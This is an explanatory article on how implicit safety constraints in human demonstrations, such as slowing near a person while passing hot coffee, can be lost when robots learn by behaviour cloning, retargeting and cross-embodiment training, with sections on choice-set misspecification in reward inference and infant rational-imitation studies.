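# Implicit Safety Constraints in Human Demonstrations and Their Loss in Transfer to Robots

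## How robots learn from human demonstrations

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstration, teaches a robot a task from recordings of a person doing it, called demonstrations. A computer uses many demonstrations to fit a policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into what its motors do next. This saves engineers from programming each movement by hand, and much of the current work on general-purpose robots depends on it. But the method copies what people do without their reasons for doing it. People slow down near someone's face and keep their fingers off hot metal, and they rarely explain why. An implicit safety constraint is a limit like these that demonstrators follow and that prevents harm, but that nobody states or labels in the data. Whether a robot learns to follow it depends partly on how the recording and training work.

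Suppose a woman passes a mug of hot coffee to a man sitting across a table. She keeps the mug low and level, steers it around his forearm, slows down near the end and lets go only once he is holding the handle. A robotics team wants a robot arm to do the same job and records her doing it many times.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, that is, as a set of inputs with the right answers attached. The input is what the sensors recorded at a given instant, and the answer is the action that the demonstrator took at that instant. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, sets out the procedure in three steps: collect the demonstrations, choose a loss function that measures how far the policy's actions lie from the demonstrator's, and adjust the policy's parameters to make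 that loss small. For continuous actions such as hand movements, a common choice is the mean squared error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here oᵢ is the i-th recorded observation, aᵢ is the action recorded with it, N is the number of pairs, and π_θ is the policy with parameters θ.

Suppose that over the next tenth of a second the woman moves the mug 2 cm forward and not at all sideways. A policy that predicts 2 cm forward and 1 cm to the left has a squared error of 1 cm² on that pair. If the man's arm is to the left, this error could spill coffee on him, but an error of 1 cm to the right, into empty air, gets the same score because the formula measures only distance from the demonstrated action. According to *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that navigate among people, the objectives of the task enter the training only implicitly, through the demonstrated behaviour. Behaviour cloning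 also assumes that the expert acts optimally, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). A detour that the woman makes because of a sore wrist therefore counts as correct, just like one that keeps the coffee away from the man.

A cloned policy's small errors accumulate. Each one moves the robot a little further from the situations in the training data, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, countered this with action chunks. Their policy outputs the next k actions at once, and in the basic version the robot executes all of them before the policy takes in a new observation. The policy then makes k times fewer decisions per task, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. Chunks also help with pauses, such as the woman's wait before she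 lets go of the mug. The camera image barely changes during a pause, so a policy that picks one action at a time has little information about when the pause should end.

Chunking also makes the robot slower to react, which matters in a space that it shares with people. The robot arms in that study ran at 50 steps a second, so a chunk of 50 actions would last one second. In the basic version, the robot would not change its planned motion if a hand reached into the mug's path during that second. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by querying the policy at every step and averaging the overlapping predictions. Their weights, exp(−m·i) with i = 0 for the oldest prediction, still give the oldest plan the most influence. Chunking may not be essential, though. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports matching its performance without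 explicit chunks, both in simulation and on real robots.

### Three routes from person to robot

Robotics teams record people in three main ways, which differ in how close the data come to commands that a robot can run.

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely while it does the task. With ALOHA, the rig that Zhao and colleagues built, the operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy their joint angles. Four webcams film the scene. The system stores 50 samples a second, each containing the images, the followers' joint positions and, as the action, the leaders' joint positions. These data capture force only indirectly. If the follower's gripper closes on a mug and stops while the operator keeps closing the leader's, the gap between the two positions determines how hard the motors squeeze.

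The equipment also affects the motion. The weight of ALOHA's leader arms keeps the operator from moving too fast. In a later study with a modified ALOHA, *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025), operators also moved slowly on purpose to improve precision and data quality. If the mug moves slowly in such data, the reason could be the rig as easily as the man across the table.

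Some teleoperation datasets include contact measurements. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 real-robot datasets, a few of them collected partly by scripts or by the robot's own policy, and 16 of the 44 include force, torque or touch signals. Images and joint positions are still the most common signals.

**People using their own bodies.** Some demonstrations are recorded without a robot. A person does the task with bare or gloved hands while head-mounted cameras, a motion-capture suit or instrumented gloves record them. The appeal of this method is that it can produce much more data than recording robots. In the tables of Ye and colleagues, the largest collection of human video, HumanNet, has 967,000 hours, while AgiBot World Beta, one of the largest robot collections, has just under 3,000. EgoDex, an 829-hour collection recorded with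 a headset, pairs first-person video with the three-dimensional positions of the wearer's head, upper body and hands.

Such recordings contain no robot joint positions or motor commands, so engineers have to reconstruct actions from the tracked hands. The hands may also hide the point of contact, and much of the surrounding scene can fall outside the frame. Video also lacks explicit information about contact forces, and *WHED* (2026), a paper on a wearable hand exoskeleton, calls this lack a "physicality gap". But FEEL puts force sensors on the fingertips and palm, and EgoEMG records the electrical activity of muscles at both wrists, which is about as close as any of these collections comes to recording effort.

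**Hand-held grippers.** The person does the task with a hand-held gripper like the robot's. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version (UMI), a 780-gram plastic gripper with a trigger and a GoPro camera as its only sensor. Software uses the video and the camera's motion sensor to work out the gripper's position, orientation and opening width. Grip force is again recorded only implicitly, in the bending of the soft fingers. The robot later carries the same fingers and camera, so the images in training and in use look almost alike.

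However, *TeleDex* (2026) notes that demonstrations made without a robot do not fully capture the robot's constraints, and that a wrist camera restricts the view of the wider scene. The man at the table may be out of shot for most of the recording. The recorded streams also have no delay between them, while a real robot's cameras, controllers and grippers add delays of anywhere from a few milliseconds to several hundred. Chi and colleagues compensate by sending commands early. They also discard demonstrations that a particular robot arm could not physically follow, but this does not remove motions that the arm can follow and that would hurt somebody.

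Newer devices capture some of the touch information that earlier ones missed. *DEX-PHD* (2026) describes a hand-held device with a robot hand that records fingertip force. Of the 21 datasets collected with hand-held devices that Ye and colleagues list, 11 include touch or force data.

Better sensors would still not record pain or reasons. When annotators add text to human video, it mostly names the activity and marks when it happened. Failed attempts are also scarce. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) observes in *Physical AI* that a valid recording of a failure can help a model predict outcomes but be unsuitable to imitate. A team that wants a policy free of such failures therefore has good reason to drop the take in which the coffee spilled over the rim. Any path that the woman considered and rejected was never recorded.

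### What counts as the same action

A robot arm has different joints, lengths and motors from a human arm, so somebody must decide which robot action matches a given human one, a problem known as the correspondence problem. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define it for any two agents, including animals, such as a dolphin that imitates a trainer's raised legs by raising its tail.

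Their formal version pairs the states of the two agents and also their sequences of actions. If both agents start in corresponding states and carry out corresponding actions, they must end in corresponding states. Many pairings satisfy this condition. To select one, someone has to choose an error measure, which sets how much weight goes to matching the actions, the intermediate states and the final result.

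In the mug example, the choice of measure changes how the robot moves. If the measure compares joint angles, a robot with a longer forearm will reproduce the bend of the woman's elbow and put the mug in the wrong place. Comparing the path of the mug fixes that, but the robot's elbow may now swing through the space where the man is sitting. A measure that compares only the mug's final position allows any route, including one above his lap. Each of these motions is a valid solution under its own measure. The man's safety affects the result only if the designer includes him in the states and gives his safety some weight in the error.

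Teleoperation avoids the problem because the demonstration already takes place on the robot, as Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues (2020) note in *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms*. The problem returns when a team moves the data to a different robot.

Retargeting, the standard way to use recordings of human bodies, converts human motion into motion that a particular robot can follow. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (Singh, Abbeel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Engineers choose matching points on the two bodies, often the fingertips. For each recording, an optimiser then searches for joint positions that bring the robot's points close to the human's while respecting the robot's limits. Checking for collisions often requires a simulated copy of the scene in which the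 person was working, and contact with objects makes the copy harder to build and the search harder to solve. Even when the geometry matches well, the forces may be wrong. Ye and colleagues warn that a retargeted motion can look plausible but still be dynamically infeasible or make contact in the wrong way.

### One policy for several bodies

Robot data are expensive, so developers increasingly pool them. Cross-embodiment learning trains a single policy on data from several bodies, human or robot. "Embodiment" means everything about the body that acts, including its shape, mass, sensors, reaction time and controller. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known pool, holds more than a million robot recordings from 22 embodiments.

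Many of the policies trained on such pools are large vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction such as "pass him the coffee" and output robot actions, often in chunks. Behaviour cloning is a common way to train them, and *LeRobot* (2026) describes its growing use for robot models meant to work across tasks and bodies. Early VLAs learned mainly from robot recordings. Recent ones also learn from human video, simulation, and general text and images from the web. A VLA may therefore have learned that hot coffee burns. But *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) stresses that knowledge at that level does not determine how a robot should move.

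Pooling also requires a common format, which can hide physical differences. Experiments with Open X-Embodiment converted actions into seven numbers that describe the movement of the robot's hand. The conversion kept each robot's own coordinate frame and control mode, so the same seven numbers can move two robots differently, as *Physical AI* notes. Quality checks on pooled data mostly detect faulty signals. Ye and colleagues converted 10,208 hours of robot data from six dataset families into one format and marked 135 hours for exclusion. Their four main checks cover sudden jumps in motion, joint angles that disagree with the recorded hand position, extreme values, and mismatches between commands and movement, so a smooth, accurately logged near miss would pass them all.

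Safety has so far received little attention in this research. Three of the researchers behind *The Embodiment Gap* sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by the stage where most of the work remains when a shared model moves to a new robot. They placed none under safety and recovery, which Domae and colleagues read as a sign that safe stopping and recovery are not yet a central research target. The sorting required judgement, and all three agreed on the stage for only 10 of the 21, though most disagreements were between neighbouring stages.

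### What a recording of the mug contains

The woman's demonstration contains different data depending on the route. The table describes demonstrations recorded with the original ALOHA and UMI equipment or, for the human-body route, a tracking headset like those used for EgoDex.

| | Teleoperation (ALOHA) | Headset video (EgoDex) | Hand-held gripper (UMI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the hand | Joint positions of the robot arms | Tracked wrist and fingers | Position and angle of the gripper |
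| Speed and pauses | Yes, at the pace the rig allows | Yes, at her natural pace | Yes, at her pace with the device in hand |
| The seated man | In the images, if a camera covers him | In the images, while she faces him | In the images, while the wrist camera points at him |
| Grip force | Implied by the gap between leader and follower | No | Implied by the bending of the soft fingers |
| Commands a robot can run | Yes, for that robot | Only after retargeting | After conversion to the robot's joints |
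| Heat of the coffee | No | No | No |
| Why she slowed down or went around his arm | No | No | No |

When the man appears in the images, his forearm is recorded as pixels, just as the sugar bowl is. Unless someone adds a label, the data do not identify him as a person whom the coffee could burn.

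## What counts as an implicit safety constraint

An implicit safety constraint is a limit that the person demonstrating a task keeps to, that prevents harm to someone or something, and that nothing in the data states. The woman at the table may always steer the mug around the man's forearm and always use her right hand, but only the first habit protects anyone.

### The three conditions

People can follow a limit that changes with conditions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for inferring the "implicit constraints" that experts obey. Its opening example is the gap between cars on a highway, which can shrink in slow, dense traffic and has to grow at high speed or in bad weather.

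The survey also separates hard constraints from soft ones. Let c(τ) be the cost of a run τ, such as the millilitres of coffee spilled. A hard constraint usually requires c(τ) = 0 on every run, while a soft one requires only that the expected cost, E[c(τ)], stay at or below some threshold ε. If ε is 1 ml, a robot that spills 20 ml on one run in twenty and nothing on the others meets the soft constraint, because it spills 1 ml on average. That spill could burn someone if the coffee is hot and near their arm, so a soft constraint would permit the accident it is meant to prevent.

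The second condition depends on the definition of harm. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines it as physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. IADC Lexicon's *Harm*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, uses a newer wording that omits "physical". Neither definition includes annoyance alone, so a politeness rule qualifies only if breaking it could hurt someone or damage something.

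"Prevents" also implies a comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) sets out the most widely accepted account of harm, which compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted or had taken some default action. For a restraint, the natural default is what the demonstrator would have done without it. If the straight, fast path to the man's hand would have hurt nobody, the woman's detour fails the second condition.

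The third condition is that the limit is not stated in the data the robot learns from. A caption, a labelled no-go zone or a recorded speed cap would make it explicit. If a supervisor tells the operators about a limit but nobody records it in the dataset, the limit is still implicit for the robot.

### Limits that look similar

A task requirement is a limit that a run must respect to count as a success. A robot asked to bring a full mug fails if the mug arrives empty, and anyone measuring success will notice. But they would still give a perfect score to a run in which the robot swings the full mug past someone's face before delivering it.

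Designers can turn a safety limit into a task requirement. In *RUMI*, a paper on a hand-held gripper for recording demonstrations, Avdiu, Bien and colleagues (2026) simulated packing a fragile light bulb and counted any run with a grip force above 10 newtons as a failure. Without this rule, a run that crushed the bulb but put it in the right box would have counted as a success.

Habits are harder to separate from safety constraints. *Bad habits–good goals?* defines a habit as a rapid, specific response to a specific context, repeated often and resistant to change. It places habits on a continuum with goal-directed behaviour, which depends on what the person knows about the outcome and how much they currently want it. A habit can still be a safety constraint, because whether a limit counts as one depends on what it prevents, not on what the person is thinking. Someone who automatically turns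 pan handles inward is preventing burns, whereas the woman's preference for her right hand doesn't prevent any harm.

The recording equipment also limits demonstrations. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected demonstrations with a joystick that moved a robot arm along only one axis at a time. The joystick, rather than any danger, made the motion slow and segmented.

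Operators' general caution with remote control has a similar effect on demonstrations. In *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) found that operators in a set of simulated tasks used only a third to two thirds of the movement the controller allowed per step. Their speed far from the object was 0.88 to 1.33 times their speed near it. Because they were similarly slow in both places, their slowness suggests a general working pace more than a response to a particular hazard.

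### Four sources of restraint

People hold back from harmful actions for four main reasons: their bodies are fragile, their strength is limited, they get tired, or they follow a social norm. The first reason covers only the demonstrator's own body. The man's skin is also fragile, but the woman protects it because people are expected not to burn each other, so her reason is a social norm.

The restraint can be a physical impossibility, a planned margin, a reflex or a choice, and each looks different in a recording.

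Demonstration data lacks examples of actions that the demonstrator physically cannot perform. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (Yaseen, Thill and Raja, 2026) shows the effect with two simulated grippers, which open to 85 mm and 140 mm. Many mugs and cans are too wide for the smaller one, so its training data contained few successful grasps around an object's body. The regions that the resulting model predicted for such grasps overlapped with the correct ones by only 26.63%, compared with 63.26% for a model trained on the wider gripper. Human demonstrations have similar gaps. A man who cannot lift a 60 kg crate above his shoulders will never hold one over a colleague's head, and nothing in his recordings will indicate that doing so would be dangerous.

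A planned margin appears as a gap between the movement and the hazard, and its size depends on both the person and the hazard. *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning* describes earlier pointing experiments in which people aimed away from a penalty zone by an amount that suited their own variability. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* gives a similar example from penalty kicks, where an experienced player can aim close to the post but a less accurate one does better aiming nearer the centre of the goal.

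Skill can also limit the margin that a person manages to keep. Hasson and Sternad (2014), in *Safety margins in older adults increase with improved control*, had 9 younger and 10 older adults move a virtual cup with a ball rolling inside it, a stand-in for a cup of coffee, over 40 cm in two seconds. They measured the margin as

EM = (E_escape − E_ball) / E_escape

where E_ball is the ball's energy and E_escape is the energy at which it would leave the cup. At zero, the ball is on the point of escaping. The older adults had less control over the ball and kept smaller margins, and both groups' margins grew with practice. A robot that learned from the early trials would therefore copy a thinner margin than one that learned from the late trials, although the cup and the ball were the same.

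Reflexes appear in the data only when something triggers them, and the team may discard that recording as a failure. Choices vary most because the alternative remains possible. Another demonstrator may choose it, or the same one may choose it when nobody is watching.

| Source | Usual form | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily fragility | Planned margin; reflex when the margin fails | A gap around hot, sharp or moving things; now and then a sudden withdrawal |
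| Limited strength | Physical impossibility; planned margin below the maximum | No heavy or forceful actions at all; lighter loads than the person could manage |
| Fatigue | Choice to slow down or rest; physical impossibility at exhaustion | Changes over a session, which a single clip does not show |
| Social norm | Choice, often hardened into habit | Differences that depend on who is present |

### A counterfactual test

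One can test whether a suspected source explains a restraint by comparing two situations that differ only in that source. If the restraint disappears when the source is removed, the source was responsible for it. If it persists, the cause may be another source, a task requirement, the equipment or a habit.

Psychologists test for habits in a similar way, by making an outcome worthless and watching whether the behaviour continues. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that if the outcome keeps some of its value, goal-directed actions can be mistaken for habits. The test for restraint has the same weakness, since a person who isn't fully convinced the danger is gone will keep holding back.

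In *Careful with That!*, Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues (2021) came close to testing whether people stop moving carefully when there is no water to spill. Fifteen volunteers moved plastic glasses between shelves and a scale. Some glasses were full to the brim with water, and others were dry, with coins and screws inside to match the weight. The full glasses took consistently longer to move. A classifier that used only the hand's motion could tell careful movements from ordinary ones about 92% of the time, but it could hardly tell heavy glasses from light ones (62%, where guessing gives 50%). The 92% excludes one volunteer who was careful with the dry glasses too, taking a median of 2.04 seconds to move them, against 1.47 for the others.

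*A Study of Human-Robot Handover through Human-Human Object Transfer* (2023) likewise found that people took longer to hand over a full cup than an empty one, and attributed this to the need to keep the cup upright.

Spilled water rarely hurts anyone, so moving a full glass of it slowly is normally a task requirement. With hot coffee, moving slowly also prevents burns. If the woman moves lukewarm coffee just as slowly, the test shows that heat is not why she is slow. Her slowness still protects the man when the coffee is hot, so it still meets the definition. Whether a restraint is a safety constraint depends on the second condition, not on the source that the test identifies.

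During a demonstration, a worker keeps a hand out of a moving machine. If the worker reaches in once the machine is off and its power is locked, fear of injury was the reason for waiting. A worker who still waits may be following a site rule or may not trust the lock. In a recording of the demonstration, these reasons all look the same as waiting for a part to be ready.

When a worker pauses after heavy lifting, researchers can look for the cause by giving the worker empty boxes of the same size. If the pauses disappear, fatigue probably caused them, and they count as a safety constraint if a tired worker would be more likely to drop a box on somebody's foot or strain their back. If the pauses continue, the worker may be waiting for the next box.

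**Carrying a knife point down** counts as an implicit safety constraint because it prevents a stabbing when somebody walks round the corner. The test alone would class it as a habit, since many cooks would do it in an empty kitchen and some would do it with a rubber knife. The rule also depends on having a body of roughly human height with its hands at its sides. An arm that hangs from the ceiling and holds a knife point down is aiming it at people's heads.

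### Three ways to lose a constraint

When a robot does something its demonstrator would have avoided, the constraint may have been lost at any of three stages. According to *SafeMimic* (2025), earlier work on learning from human video and on retargeting human motion generally avoids the issue of safety, so studies of these methods seldom show at which stage the loss occurred.

A safety constraint may be missing from the demonstrations themselves. In the light-bulb simulation, operators who could feel when the gripper made contact squeezed the bulb with an average force of 5.66 newtons. Without that feedback, they averaged 18.46 newtons, and the policy trained on those demonstrations broke the bulb in every run. Better training on the same recordings would probably have done little to help, because they contained no gentle grip for the policy to copy.

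A constraint can also be in the data without the policy learning it. The clearest evidence concerns speed. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) reports on a policy trained only on the fastest recordings in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. These recordings were 1.5 times as fast as the full collection, but the policy ran only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on everything. The study did not measure safety, but there is reason to expect similar losses there because behaviour cloning minimises average error. If the man leans forward in one recording out of fifty, a policy that ignores him is wrong for only a few seconds of that recording, and the average error barely rises.

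In the remaining case, the policy learns the constraint correctly, but the constraint is wrong for the new body. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) studied algorithms that infer forbidden states from safe demonstrations. They proved that, under idealised conditions, such an algorithm recovers the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid a crash (the "tube" of the title). This set usually extends beyond the obstacle, and in their simulations it was larger for a sluggish vehicle than for an agile one. Similarly, a heavy robot that stays only as far from the man's arm as the woman did may be too close to stop in time.

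The remedy depends on the stage at which the constraint was lost. If it is missing from the data, the team needs other sensors or new demonstrations. If the policy did not learn it, the team needs to change the training or add examples of the rare situation. If it no longer fits, the team has to work it out again for the new robot's body. To tell the last two cases apart, the team can run the policy on the robot that recorded the demonstrations. If the policy behaves safely there but unsafely on the new robot, the change of body is the likely cause.

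### Limits that the robot does not need

The mismatch can also make a robot too cautious. Qadri and colleagues show that an agile vehicle that inherits a constraint from a sluggish one will avoid states it could have handled safely. Because the new vehicle plans its own route around the forbidden region, a transferred constraint in their setting errs only towards caution, as long as the vehicle can still complete its task. A cloned policy has no planning step, so it can be too cautious or not cautious enough.

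Needless limits can slow a robot down. A policy cloned from the joystick demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up an object. Li, Jain and colleagues then trained a policy that could move along all axes at once and received rewards for progress towards the goal, and it took 12 seconds. Li, Liu and Zhao sped up demonstrations wherever the operator had left slack, up to the controller's limits. When they merged at most two steps into one, success rates on all four simulated tasks matched or exceeded those of the original policy, so much of the slowness in those tasks was unnecessary.

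Neither method checks why the demonstrator held back. In one of the joystick study's simpler tests, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, and followed two edges of a grid to reach the opposite corner. The trained agent cut diagonally across the middle, where no demonstration had gone. This was harmless because the middle of the grid was empty. On the table, the shortest route to the man's hand may run across his forearm, and a reward based only on progress would favour that route.

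## Why a demonstration does not show the reason for restraint

When the woman steers the mug around the man's forearm, the detour is evidence of concern for his arm only if she could have taken the shorter route. If a pile of books blocked that route, she would have taken the detour regardless of what she valued. Inferring people's values from their actions therefore requires knowing the choice set, which is everything they could have done.

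### The Boltzmann choice model

A common way to formalise this is the Boltzmann model, in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a general version that covers many kinds of feedback. For a single action it reads

P(a | θ, C) = exp(β · r_θ(a)) / Σ_{a′ ∈ C} exp(β · r_θ(a′))

The left side is the probability that the person takes action a. θ stands for the person's values, and the reward r_θ(a) measures how good action a is according to those values. The sum runs over every action a′ in the choice set C. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action, from choosing at random when β is zero to almost always picking the best one when β is high.

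Suppose the woman passes the mug slowly. She may value gentleness or speed, and a learning program starts by treating the two as equally likely. If she values gentleness, a slow pass is worth 2 to her and a fast one 0. If she values speed, these values are swapped. Let β be 1.

If she could have moved fast, the probability of a slow pass is e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 for someone who values gentleness and e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) ≈ 0.12 for someone who values speed. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that she values gentleness:

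(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

Now suppose that a stiff shoulder rules out fast movement. The choice set contains only the slow pass, so the formula gives it a probability of 1 under both explanations. The demonstration therefore provides no evidence about whether the demonstrator values gentleness, and the probability of gentleness stays at 0.5.

The robot's shoulder is not stiff, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.5 affects what it does. At 0.88, a slow pass has an expected reward of about 1.76 and a fast one about 0.24, so a robot that maximises expected reward will move slowly. At 0.5, both passes have an expected reward of 1, so any small bonus for finishing early would make the robot choose the fast one.

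More recordings do not necessarily help. Three slow passes raise the probability that she values gentleness to more than 0.99 if the program is told that she could have moved fast, but even a thousand leave it at 0.5 if the program is told that she could not. Usually nobody tells the program either way. If it starts with even odds on whether she could move fast, the probability that she values gentleness is 0.63 after one slow pass, 0.56 after ten and 0.50 after fifty. The probability falls because, with β at 1, even a person who values gentleness would make a fast pass about one time in eight if she could, so a long unbroken run of slow passes suggests that she has no choice.

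Even when she could move fast, her choice to move slowly does not show her reason. A third possible explanation is that she wants to keep the tablecloth clean. If this explanation has the same rewards as gentleness and all three start with the same probability, then after one freely chosen slow pass, gentleness and the tablecloth each have a probability of 0.47. More slow passes will not separate them. The two reasons would lead to different behavior if the robot carried a sealed steel flask, which cannot stain anything but can still hit the man in the face.

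### When the learner misjudges the options

Attention, like a stiff shoulder, can limit a person's choice set. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts because their packaging is flashy, and buys them. A robot that assumes she compared them with the cheaper pack will wrongly infer that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

Freedman and colleagues call such errors choice set misspecification and sort them into five classes by comparing the person's real set of options with the set the learner assumes. A class is labeled A if the person could have given the best demonstration across both sets, judged by their true values, and B if that demonstration exists only in the assumed set. The number in the label depends on how the assumed set differs from the real one.

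To compare the classes, they simulated a person and a learner in four 20-by-20 gridworlds, each with a start in one corner, a goal in the opposite corner and varying amounts of lava in between. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in their choice set. The learner inferred the reward from it twice, once with the correct choice set and once with a wrong one. Regret is the reward the learner lost by planning with the wrong set, so a negative value means the mistake helped. Each class had 24 runs.

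| Class | Could the person give the best demonstration? | Learner's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlaps the real one | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Partly overlaps the real one | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. Swapping the real and assumed sets turns A1 into A2 and reverses the sign of the regret, and Freedman and colleagues prove that the average is zero when both directions are equally likely. In practice, one direction may be more likely than the other. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) write in *I Know What You Meant* that existing methods often assume a person can demonstrate anything the robot is mechanically able to do, which makes the assumed set too large.

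B3 had by far the worst results. Its mean regret was nine times that of B2, and its worst run had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for B2's worst run. B3 is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the learner assumes.

At the table, this could happen if the woman's only ways to reach the man were to pass the mug over his forearm or close to his face. She chooses the forearm because it is less dangerous. The learner assumes a different set of routes, which leaves out the one past his face and includes a safe one around the edge of the table that she cannot take. Her route looks reckless compared with the safe one, so the learner infers that she likes to carry hot coffee over people's arms.

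The choice sets in these runs were random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tested a more natural mistake in a fifth gridworld, where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. This person overlooked a route that avoided the lava altogether, and the learner's regret was 0.666.

All of these results concern a wrong model of the person's options. Freedman and colleagues distinguish that model from the robot's own action space, which stayed the same throughout, so their regret figures do not measure what happens when a faster or stronger robot takes over the task. A robot could model the woman's stiff shoulder perfectly and still have learned nothing about whether she would approve of a fast pass.

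### Which way to err

Jonnavittula and Losey accept that a learner will get the choice set wrong and ask which mistake is less harmful. In their example, a person steers an assistive robot arm with a joystick and wants to keep a cup of coffee upright, but even their best attempt spills three quarters of it. If the learner's choice set includes keeping the cup level, it infers that the person wanted to spill the coffee.

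Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for an idealised person who always picks their best option, a learner that assumes the person had too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, whereas one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing. They recommend erring towards too few, and their algorithm compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones that the person could probably have given. It generates these by adding noise to the motion or by working out what would have happened with fewer or steadier joystick commands. Most of these alternatives spill even more coffee, so the learner infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. In a study with ten students and a real robot arm, this method recovered the intended rewards more accurately than two earlier methods.

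Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend the opposite, a large assumed set, partly because a set that was too large helped slightly in A2, where the person could give the best demonstration. But someone with a stiff shoulder or an awkward joystick may be unable to give that demonstration. The same error then falls under B2, where it did harm on average, so Jonnavittula and Losey's advice seems to fit physically limited demonstrators better. The two papers also disagree about how too small a set affects the learner's confidence. It tended to make the learner overconfident in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, while Jonnavittula and Losey's proof and simulations point to underconfidence.

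However, learning nothing can be a serious safety failure. Jonnavittula and Losey call their approach risk-averse because the learner stays uncertain about the reward, but the robot may not move cautiously. If the woman could have moved fast and the learner assumes that she couldn't, it discards real evidence of gentleness and stays at 0.5, where a small reward for speed is enough to make the robot move fast.

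Waiting for demonstrators to reveal their limits is slow, because they are trying to show the task done well. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt the mug or flip it over completely, the chance of seeing even one flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29% when β is 5. A team could instead ask the woman to pass an empty plastic cup as fast as she can. If she does it in half the time, she was probably able to move the hot mug faster too. In the earlier example, learning that she could have moved faster would raise the probability of gentleness after one slow pass from 0.63 to 0.88.

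### Infants and the head touch

Infants may take a demonstrator's options into account before they can talk, though psychologists dispute this. Most of the evidence comes from a task in which an adult switches on a lamp by leaning forward and pressing it with her forehead. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed this to 14-month-olds. Some infants saw the adult do it with her hands free on the table, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands.

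When the infants could play with the lamp a week later, 69% of those who had seen the adult's hands free tried the head touch, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied (reported in Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*). The original explanation, known as rational imitation, was that infants considered what else the adult could have done. If she used her head although her hands were free, there was probably a reason to copy her. If her hands were occupied, she had to use her head, but the infants could use their own hands.

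Some later studies found the same difference. Gellén and Buttelmann (2017), in *Fourteen-Month-Olds Adapt Their Imitative Behavior in Light of a Model's Constraints*, tested 82 infants with the head touch and a second odd action, switching on a box by sitting on it. In the first 20 seconds of the first trial, 19% copied the adult when her hands were free and 3% when they were occupied. Most infants saw both conditions, and they copied more often overall when the adult's hands were free. But the difference did not appear among infants who started with a box that played a sound instead of lighting up.

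Heimann and colleagues found no difference. The head touch was copied by 12 of the 26 children who saw the adult with her hands free and 17 of the 37 who saw her hands covered, or 46% of each group. The adult in their study did not shiver or say she was cold, and they suggest that infants may need such cues to understand why her hands are unavailable. Age may matter too. Gellén and Buttelmann (2019, *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life*) tested 293 children aged 18, 24 and 36 months. Older children copied more overall, but none of the three age groups copied significantly more when the adult's hands were free.

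Researchers also disagree about what causes the difference when it does appear. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, attribute it to the blanket, which may distract infants from the head touch. They repeated the original conditions and found copying rates of 71% with free hands and 29% with occupied hands. But when the adult had worn the blanket during a five-minute warm-up, 73% of infants copied her even though her hands were occupied. If infants were reasoning about her options, this rate should have stayed low.

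Paulus and colleagues offered a different account, based on the infants' own movements. Infants put their hands on the table for support when they lean forward, so they may copy more readily when the adult's hands are there too. In one of their experiments, infants also copied often when the adult rested her hands on two balls on the table. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that the results behind this account have other explanations. The account also has difficulty explaining the Beisert result, in which infants who were used to the blanket copied an adult whose hands were not on the table.

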